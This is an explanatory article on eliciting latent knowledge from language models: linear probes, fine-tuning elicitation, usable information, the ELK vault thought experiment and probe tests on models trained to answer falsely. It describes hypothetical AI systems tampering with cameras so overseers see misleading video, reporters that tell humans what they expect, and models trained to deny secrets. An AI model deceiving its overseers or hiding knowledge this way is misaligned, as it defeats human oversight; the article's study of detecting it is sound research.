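# Reading a model's activations versus eliciting knowledge from its weights

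## Weights, activations and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. When people say that a model "knows" that Paris is in France, they can mean two things. One is that the fact is in the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input. The other is that the model is using the fact as it processes a particular text, in which case the fact shows in the activations, the numbers the model computes from its weights and that text.

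Case-specific knowledge is what the model has inferred about the current input, as represented in its activations on that input. For example, a model summarising a contract may have detected a mistake in it. Stored knowledge is what the weights would let the model produce or use on some input, whether or not the current input calls it up. For example, the same model may be able to explain how to pick a lock if given the right prompt.

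Researchers usually read a model's activations by training a small classifier on them. They find out what knowledge the weights hold by training the model a little further and checking whether an unused ability appears, or by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself.

### The forward pass

One run of a model over one input is a forward pass:

h = f(θ, x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input and h for all the activations. Once training ends, θ no longer changes, so any difference in h between two inputs comes from x.

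Inside f, the model cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) writes a layer's output as its input plus an attention term plus an MLP term. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The running sum that the layers add to is called the residual stream. It consists of activations, while the weights are in the attention and MLP modules that write to it. Since h contains a vector for every token at every layer, anyone reading activations has to choose which tokens and layers to look at.

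### One fact, stored and in use

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays" to give an idealised picture of how weights can hold a fact. By the time the model has processed "Jordan", the residual stream contains a direction that stands for Michael Jordan the person. The MLP weights connect this direction to others that stand for facts about him, and they add those directions to the stream whenever his is active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the weights to the wiring of a switchboard. On this view, the link from Paris to France is always in the weights, even when the prompt is about dogs and the activations need not carry anything about France.

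It is harder to find where a model's weights store a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) placed the storage of facts in the MLP modules of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. It tested this by rewriting the weights of a single module so that the model would associate the Space Needle with Paris. Hochman and colleagues have since complicated this account. They took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and let only some layers process the name. In the layers between, they substituted activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. In both models they tried (LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B), the name typically had to be processed in several layers, often with gaps between them, for the model to answer "German". For most facts, a different, deeper set of layers also sufficed. The modules involved also vary between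 model families. In Qwen-based models, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the end of the subject's name. For now, nobody can read a fact directly off one location in a model, so saying that the weights store it is mostly a claim about what they would do given a suitable input.

The fact appears more briefly in the activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a set of true and false sentences on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" and asked where a model represents their truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two worked examples, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to label TRUE or FALSE. They replaced the activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and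 measured how far each swap pushed the answer towards TRUE. Swaps at the city's name had an effect, as expected, and so did swaps at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Swaps at the statement's last word and its full stop also had an effect, and Marks and Tegmark thought these activations probably represented the statement's truth. Activations can therefore represent "Paris is in France" both as an attribute of the name and as the truth of the finished sentence.

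A model can assign a high probability to a word that makes a sentence false. For example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Across negated city sentences like this one, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.63 between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it.

The prompt also determines which stored fact the model recalls. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts that name a year, where the right answer depends on the year. The weights stay the same, and the year shifts the activations towards the answer that was correct at that time.

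Activations also contain some information that was never in the weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) looked at prompts that state the name of a user's dog, Pepper, and later ask for it. Swapping activations from this prompt into an otherwise identical one with "Rocky" had no effect at the word "dog" in the question. Swapping them at the name produced the whole change in the answer, up to the late layers. The model was reading the name from where the prompt had stated it.

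### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Much of the work on knowledge that models contain but do not output goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making powerful AI systems safe. The problem in the title is usually called ELK.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system's core is a predictor that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches over many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

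Some action sequences produce a good video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. Adding cameras would help only until the search found a plan that worked against those too. But a predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The latent knowledge is this information about the tampering, which affects the predicted video but isn't visible in it.

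To elicit this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter. The term now covers any trained component that uses a model's internals to answer questions about what the model knows. They picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then rendering a video. The reporter is a second output branch, or "head", that shares all of the first step and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct training answers only for situations simple enough for them to follow. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will continue to answer honestly in situations that people can't follow.

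"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses thought experiments to test whether a way of training the reporter would work. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable predictor for which the method fails. One such case is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely that case is in practice.

In the breaker's main test case the predictor does inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph of variables with arrows between them, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it:

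P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

A variable can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions to their actual values, then computes the joint distribution of all the other variables given those values. It uses this distribution to predict the rest of the video. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the distribution must include the tampering. The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net in this test case, but theirs has different variables.

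Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has inferred into values for the human variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space, while the human net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human variable accordingly.

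Training may produce a human simulator instead. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers with that conclusion. The person's conclusion is correct on every training question, so the human simulator gives the same answers as the direct translator and has the same loss. Their answers differ when the video is misleading. If the diamond is stolen in a way no viewer could detect, and the question is whether it is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Labelling errors make training more likely to produce a human simulator, because it reproduces the errors and so gets a lower loss.

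When ARC announced the report, it named the mapping from an AI's model of the world to a human's as the core difficulty. *Prizes for ELK proposals* restates the worry that a search for any mapping at all between the two models may find one that copies the observations and infers the rest as a human would.

Several remedies in the report look promising at first. One is to have better-informed people label harder cases, but training can then produce a reporter that simulates those people. Another is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning and a direct translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's net and the model of human reasoning does not, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator. The breaker finds a counterexample to every remedy in the report, though Christiano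 put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center then invited outside proposals, received 197 in early 2022 and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

### What the reporter is supposed to read

The report's appendix has pseudocode in which the reporter is a function of a question, its own parameters and a quantity z. The predictor's parameters determine how it computes z from observations, but z describes a single case, namely a particular stretch of video, the actions taken and their results. A direct translator therefore translates the predictor's inferred state of that case, not everything the predictor has learned.

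Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack in which the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors, unknown to any human, to corrupt a computer's memory under innocent-looking conditions. This fact is part of the net's learned structure and holds for every input, whereas the fact that somebody is using the flaw now, on this camera, is part of the inferred state. A direct translator has to report that "the camera has been tampered with" but can leave out the physics.

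A natural interpretation equates the learned structure of the net with a model's weights and the inferred state with its activations, though Christiano and colleagues do not describe their test case in those words. They come closest when they discuss a penalty under which reporters choose "which of the predictor's activations they depend on". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) explicitly defines ELK as a search for patterns in a network's activations that track the true state of the world. The correspondence is inexact. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2021 report that the same parameters can serve many parts of a net, much as one set of physical laws serves every atom, so an arrow in the net need not have weights of its own. The distinction between weights and activations is even less clear for a predictor that trains another model while it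 works on an input, a case they treat separately. With these reservations, the reporter in the original problem belongs with the tools that read activations.

### The tools

The simplest such tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs a model on sentences with known labels, such as true and false, records the activation vector h at a chosen token and layer, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the probe as a flat surface that separates two clouds of points, with the "truth direction" perpendicular to the surface. Researchers usually find w by logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark also used a method without optimisation, in which w is the mean of the true activations minus the mean of the false ones.

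A reporter can also be much larger than a probe. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them in English. *Activation Oracles* extends the idea to a wider range of training questions.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than the original training used, so that its weights change. It can add something new to a model or bring out something the weights already held. Researchers call it fine-tuning-based elicitation when a few examples are enough to make a model show an ability it already has. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains an addition BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and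 the inner dimension is 8, B and A together have 65,536 trainable numbers, 1/256 of the 16.8 million in W.

Model diffing compares two versions of a model, typically from before and after fine-tuning, to find out what the training changed. It can compare either their weights or the activations they compute on the same input.

Testing any of these tools requires a model whose hidden knowledge is already known. Researchers can create one by training a model organism, a model given a known hidden property. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, for example, describes models trained to use a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender, and to deny knowing it when asked.

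Many of the results are given as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even a high AUROC does not determine the cut-off between "true" and "false", which anyone using the probe on a single new case will need.

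A good score also doesn't show where the knowledge came from. A probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in its training sentences. A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning may have learned the answer from the fine-tuning examples. A reporter that is itself a language model can draw on facts about Paris in its own weights. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested such reporters on knowledge that the model under study should have added during processing, and found that their descriptions reflected only what the reporters' own weights contained. Which facts, then, can each method recover from a model, and how can we tell that they came from that model?

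## What each method can reach in principle

A model's weights and input determine its activations, so the activations cannot contain information absent from both. Reading them is worthwhile because the model has already done some processing of the input, and how much that processing helps depends on who or what reads the activations.

### Information in a usable form

Mutual information is the usual measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the number of bits by which knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. By the data processing inequality, applying a fixed function to data cannot increase the data's mutual information with another quantity. When a model's weights are fixed, its activations are a function of the text. Suppose the text is a set of sentences about cities, half of them true. Each sentence determines its own label, since "The city of Chicago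 is in Canada" is false whoever reads it, so the text already has the full one bit of mutual information with the label. By this measure, the activations add nothing to the text, even if the model knows geography.

The measure ignores how hard it is to get the bit out. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. They define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of functions the reader is able to use:

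H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label Y after seeing X, and ∅ is an empty input. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in the average error, in bits, of the best predictor in V when it sees X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, processing X can increase it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same example of decrypting a text, which increases the information a reader can use.

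For example, suppose a layer's activations include two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a statement is true exactly when they differ. The pair determines whether the statement is true, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear probe can do no better than assign every statement a probability of one half, so its usable information is zero. If a later layer computes whether a and b differ and writes the result to a separate coordinate, a linear probe can read the whole bit there. The data processing inequality still holds because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

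When a linear probe can tell true statements from false ones at some layer, the model has probably done most of the computation needed to distinguish them by that point. When the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear function can't read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this as high total information with low usable information. It also uses a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a representation adds beyond some other variable. If that variable is the text, the measure gives what the activations add for a particular reader. They can add a lot for a linear classifier, which gets little about geography from raw text. They may add almost nothing for a reporter that is itself a large language model, since it may get nearly everything from the text.

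No choice of V helps with a fact that the input doesn't call up. Whether a given model's weights link Paris to France is the same on every input, and a probe can't learn to detect something that never varies in its training data. The activations on an unrelated text also may not carry the fact at all. The researcher can put the fact into the input, as Marks and Tegmark did with their city sentences, but has to think of the question first. A second model supplies the missing variation, and comparing the two models can sometimes reveal traces that fine-tuning left in the activations on unrelated text.

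### What a probe can learn by itself

A larger V makes more information usable but makes a positive result harder to interpret. A big enough neural network, given activations that identify "Chicago" and "Canada", could learn from its training labels which cities are in which countries. Even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. With 4,096 activations per token, it can fit any labelling of 4,097 sentences, barring special alignments among the points, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new sentences.

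Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Their example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe has to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the construction in two steps. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabels the whole corpus accordingly. If "walk" draws "preposition", it's a preposition everywhere. The activations can't represent this arbitrary rule, so a probe that gets the tags right must have recognised the words and memorised their tags. The score is

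selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes had higher selectivity than multilayer ones at similar accuracy on the real task. An earlier paper had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

The control task also has problems. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that it doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the vocabulary and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on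 real tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. The paper questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. That doubt is reasonable, because activations that clearly identify words will help with any labelling of words, including a random one.

A control also has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as random labels on inputs. If every input is a different sentence, a probe can memorise these labels but will score at chance on new sentences, however powerful it is. For city sentences, a closer match to Hewitt and Liang's design would give each city a random label shared by all sentences about it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tailored its controls to possible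 shortcuts. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

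Beating a control doesn't show which property the probe has found. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that "widely believed by experts" would fit most true/false datasets about as well as "true" does. The two properties give different labels exactly where a model knows something that experts don't.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue for simple probes by considering two models that give identical output scores on every input. Each model computes its scores by multiplying its final activations by an output matrix. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. Bias terms also allow a constant shift, which makes the map affine. A type of probe shouldn't be able to read a property in one model and miss it in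 the other merely because their coordinates differ, so they require the family of probes to stay the same under affine maps. They also require it to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which is their definition of shallow. Only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet both requirements, and linear probes have degree 1.

A quadratic probe adds products such as ab, which are enough to tell whether a and b differ. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic one has 8,394,753. To use fewer coefficients, Lee and Kondor build quadratic probes from a few products of linear functions. On a task that required comparing tokens, a single product raised the AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points over linear probes across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

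The proof establishes less than the conclusion suggests. The family of multilayer probes of a fixed width is also invariant under affine maps, because the first layer can absorb them, and only the requirement that the probes form a linear space rules it out. The theorem covers final activations, while most truth probes read middle layers. Linear probes are also usually fitted with a penalty on large weights, which makes the result depend on the coordinates.

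### When fine-tuning cannot have taught the answer

With fine-tuning, as with a strong probe, the training examples may have supplied the answer. Sometimes counting is enough to rule this out.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on the answers to 20 of 200 unrelated questions, each with four equally likely answers. At 2 bits per answer, the training labels carry 40 bits. Because the questions are unrelated, the labels give no information about the other 180 answers, which would take another 360 bits to specify. Guessing gets 45 of the 180 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.8. A model that gets 70 right is more than four standard deviations above chance, and one that gets 150 right must already have had most of the answers, or the means of working them out, in its weights. The training examples can only have taught it the format or that it should answer at all.

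The argument holds only if the facts are unrelated in every way that training could exploit. If half the correct answers were option A, 20 examples would be enough to reveal this, and always choosing A would get about 90 right. Wording that gives away the answer would cause a similar problem. Without such patterns, the argument applies equally well to a probe trained on the same 20 labels.

High accuracy after a few examples doesn't show that a model already had a skill if the skill follows one short rule. For example, a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet has only 25 possible shifts. Specifying the shift takes fewer than 5 bits, and one decoded word is usually enough to identify it. A model that decodes 180 new messages after 20 examples may have already known this cipher, or it may have learned the shift from the examples and applied a general ability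 to move letters. The score is the same in both cases, and limiting the number of trainable parameters, as some elicitation experiments do, doesn't distinguish them, because a very small update can hold 5 bits. A more informative check is to give the same examples to a comparable model that never had the skill.

A low score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. There may have been too few examples, or the training may have failed to elicit it.

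### Fine-tuning as a kind of probe

For small changes to the weights, fine-tuning and probing are mathematically close. Let s(x; θ) be one of the model's output scores, such as its preference for "true" over "false" on input x. If fine-tuning changes the weights θ by a small amount δ, then

s(x; θ + δ) ≈ s(x; θ) + ∇s(x; θ) · δ

where the gradient ∇s lists how fast the score changes with each weight. The original weights fix the gradient for every input, so choosing δ amounts to fitting a linear classifier whose features are gradients.

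Those features contain the activations. Consider a layer that multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W to give z = Wa. Let g be the backward signal, the rate at which the score changes with each entry of z. The chain rule gives

gradient of s with respect to W = g aᵀ

and a small change ΔW therefore moves the score by about gᵀ ΔW a, summed over tokens. A linear probe on this layer uses only a. Fine-tuning also uses g, which depends on what the later layers would do with a change.

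A LoRA update with an inner dimension of 1 shows the connection. It adds a column b times a row c to W, which changes the score by about (g·b)(c·a). The factor c·a is a linear probe on the layer's input. The update adds b, scaled by the probe's output, to the layer's output, and g·b measures how much that direction affects the answer.

If only the output layer is trainable, the approximation becomes exact. The score is w·h, where h is the vector of final activations, and changing w to w + Δw gives (w + Δw)·h, which is a linear probe on h. Lee and Kondor assume that the output matrix has full rank, in which case the complete list of output scores determines h by a linear map. Any linear probe on h is then also a linear function of the output scores, so knowledge that does not affect those scores must be looked for in earlier layers.

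The approximation fails when the weights change enough to alter the gradient itself. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, ua − 1), where u is a weight and a is an activation. With u = 0.5 and a = 1, the output and its gradient are both 0, so the approximation predicts that changing u will have no effect. But raising u to 1.6 gives an output of 0.6. If that neuron triggers the recall of a fact, a large enough update can bring out knowledge that neither the activations nor the gradients showed on this input. Gradient descent may not find that update because it starts from the same zero gradient. It needs other examples or changes to other weights to push the neuron past its threshold. Many language models use smoother functions, whose gradients in this region are small but not zero.

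Large updates can also do harm. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image datasets. On average, fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than linear probing on images like those in training, but 7 points less accurate on images that differed from them systematically. The paper's explanation is that the new output layer starts out random, and the lower layers change to suit the training images while it is still settling. Fitting the output layer first and then fine-tuning everything was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of image. Tomihari and Sato (2024) studied this two-stage method in language models, using the linear approximation above, and found that the features change less during fine-tuning when probing comes first. Elicitation experiments that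 keep a language model's own output layer avoid the random start, so the 7-point loss may not carry over to them.

### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a belief or other attitude occurrent if it is active at the time, as when somebody judges that France has won more medals than Australia. A dispositional attitude is usually inactive but can become active, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones.

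Dispositional attitudes are hard to delimit. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. But a system that believes p arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, which would make the log infinite. He considers restricting the log to occurrent attitudes, to the most significant ones, or to those that match a search.

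The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates standing beliefs, whose contents the mind stores, from tacit ones, which a person has never considered but could easily derive. Its example of a tacit belief is that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. A correct answer after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model retrieved the answer from storage or derived it. This matters for removing a fact from a model, because deleting a stored answer may leave the model able to derive it.

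Behaviour can also conceal a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and tells nobody. A philosopher who defines belief by dispositions can reply that the Muscovite would speak up in a different political climate, or can count his silent inner speech among the dispositions. Fine-tuning a model that denies its secret is like changing the political climate, and reading its activations is like listening for the inner speech.

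An occurrent judgment can conflict with dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely judge that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they weren't, and describes their belief as "in-between". Chalmers suggests treating language models similarly when their verdict on a question depends on the prompt. On this view, they make different judgments at different times and have no stable belief. A probe reading from one prompt is then evidence only about the judgment the model makes on that prompt.

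Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify even which kind of attitude a model has towards a claim. People sometimes accept a claim without believing it, acting on it for practical purposes. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief responds to evidence, so telling them apart requires observing behaviour in many contexts. A probe could in principle run in those contexts, but it would need a dataset designed to separate the two attitudes, and Friedman and Duede regard designing one as a research task in itself.

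Interpretationism, the view that a system's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour, leads to a more radical objection. Several incompatible sets of beliefs might make sense of the same behaviour equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that a thought log would then depend on the interpreter's choices, and that defenders of thought logs must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. Experiments on model organisms avoid this question in practice because a method's score depends only on whether it recovers the planted secret.

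Chalmers also distinguishes two possible sources of an internal state's content: the information it carries about the world and the use the system makes of it. Probes rely on information. Researchers can test for use by changing the state and watching the output. In a model trained on the board game Othello, changing the activations from "black tile on e4" to "white tile on e4" produced moves that suited a white tile. The gradient g aᵀ combines information and use, since a holds the layer's input and g measures how a change at that layer would affect the answer.

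### A model trained inside the activations

Chalmers's match between dispositions and weights isn't exact even in ordinary models. When a prompt gives the name of a user's dog and asks for it much later, the name is stored in the activations until the model uses it. For the length of that prompt, the name functions like a standing belief.

Christiano and colleagues consider an extreme version, which they call "learned learning". A predictor that has identified the kinds of objects in a scene might train a special-purpose model, while processing that one input, to simulate how the objects interact. From the outside, the inner model's learned parameters would be part of the predictor's activations. The inner model could also have latent knowledge that the predictor's answer doesn't reveal.

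A reporter would then need to translate from a different inner model on each input, so it would have to train a new inner reporter each time. Christiano and colleagues want it to do this with whatever method solves the original problem, but they worry that it will instead become a "meta-human-simulator", which trains an inner reporter to answer as a human would. The training loss does not rule this out, just as it does not rule out the ordinary human simulator.

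None of the standard tools fits this case well. A linear probe relies on a direction meaning the same thing on every input, but each inner model may encode information differently. Comparing the predictor's weights with those of an earlier version could reveal a change in how it trains inner models, but not what a particular inner model has learned. Fine-tuning the predictor would affect an inner model only indirectly, by changing how the predictor trains it.

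Christiano and colleagues suggest some tentative remedies. People could locate the inner learner, apply the elicitation method to it directly, and use the results to train the outer reporter. They could require the reporter to supply evidence that its answer came from a sound elicitation process. A good enough method might also work on the inner model unchanged, though Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they examined would. They also describe a predictor that uses an inner model to decide what to write in a scratch space. The calculation there may build up further knowledge, so there would be two places to search. They set these cases aside until somebody solves the simpler translation problem, and said they had very little idea how hard the cases would be.

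## Probe tests on models trained to give false answers

Suppose a model can work out that 23 + 45 is 68 but has been trained to give a different answer on certain prompts. If it still works out the right sum on those prompts, a probe may be able to read that sum from the activations. To test this, researchers train a model to make a known error. They then train a probe on prompts where the model answers correctly and apply it to prompts where the model answers falsely.

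### Training with labels

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, turns the probe's score into a probability that a statement is true:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The loss for a training statement is −log p if the statement is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. If w and b start at zero, every statement initially gets a probability of 0.5. Each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w for every statement, where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. This moves w towards the activations of true statements and away from those of false ones. Once the probe classifies a statement correctly and confidently, y − p is close to zero, so later steps depend mostly on the statements it still gets wrong.

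Difference in means sets w to the average activation on true statements minus the average activation on false ones. With equal numbers of each, the first training step of logistic regression moves w in the same direction.

Difference in means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose an activation vector is y(1, 0) + s(1, 1), where y is now +1 for true and −1 for false, and s is something irrelevant, such as the topic. The difference in means is along (1, 0), which gives a score of y + s. A true statement with s = −2 then scores −1, lower than a false one with s = 2, which scores +1. Logistic regression can find (1, −1), which cancels s and separates the statements perfectly. But (1, 0) is the direction to add to the activations to change y alone, because adding (1, −1) would also change s. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish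 the direction that best separates true from false from the direction along which the model's representation moves when the truth value changes.

### Training without labels

Both methods need correct labels, which nobody has for the most important questions in the vault problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

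The researcher first writes each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on each. These two texts are a contrast pair. The next step is to subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", because otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word. The researcher then fits w and b to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

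L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The other term is the confidence loss, which is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.3. Then

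consistency loss = (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01

confidence loss = 0.3² = 0.09

and the total is 0.10. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a consistency loss of zero, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.75, so the answer is yes.

If the probe had given 0.3 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No", the loss would also be 0.10, so the loss can't determine whether high scores mean true or false. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used the test set's labels for this one choice, picking whichever reading was more accurate.

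*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The paper also tested whether starting a prompt with wrongly answered questions would lead the models to give more wrong answers. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore stayed accurate when the model's answers got worse, although a few wrong examples in a prompt influence a model much less than training does.

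### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. This produced 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob".

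When Bob adds, the first digit of his answer is one too high, so he rejects "23 + 45 = 68" and accepts "23 + 45 = 78". He thinks the most populous city in a region is its capital. To judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words like "not" and "never". Mallen and colleagues chose such rules because they resemble plausible human mistakes more than random errors do.

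In the main experiment, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The easy questions were the easiest quarter of each set, and the hard questions were the hardest quarter. They ranked sums, for example, by the size of the smaller number. This setup imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and the model may answer the rest falsely.

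On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives. A probe could learn to detect either one, just as the vault's reporter could become a direct translator or a human simulator. Bob's prompts separate the two. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of the gap between false and correct answers it recovered:

recovered share = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

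The floor and ceiling are both AUROC scores measured against the correct answers. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap when calculated from unrounded scores. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

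| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All questions to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.69 | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component of contrast pairs | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

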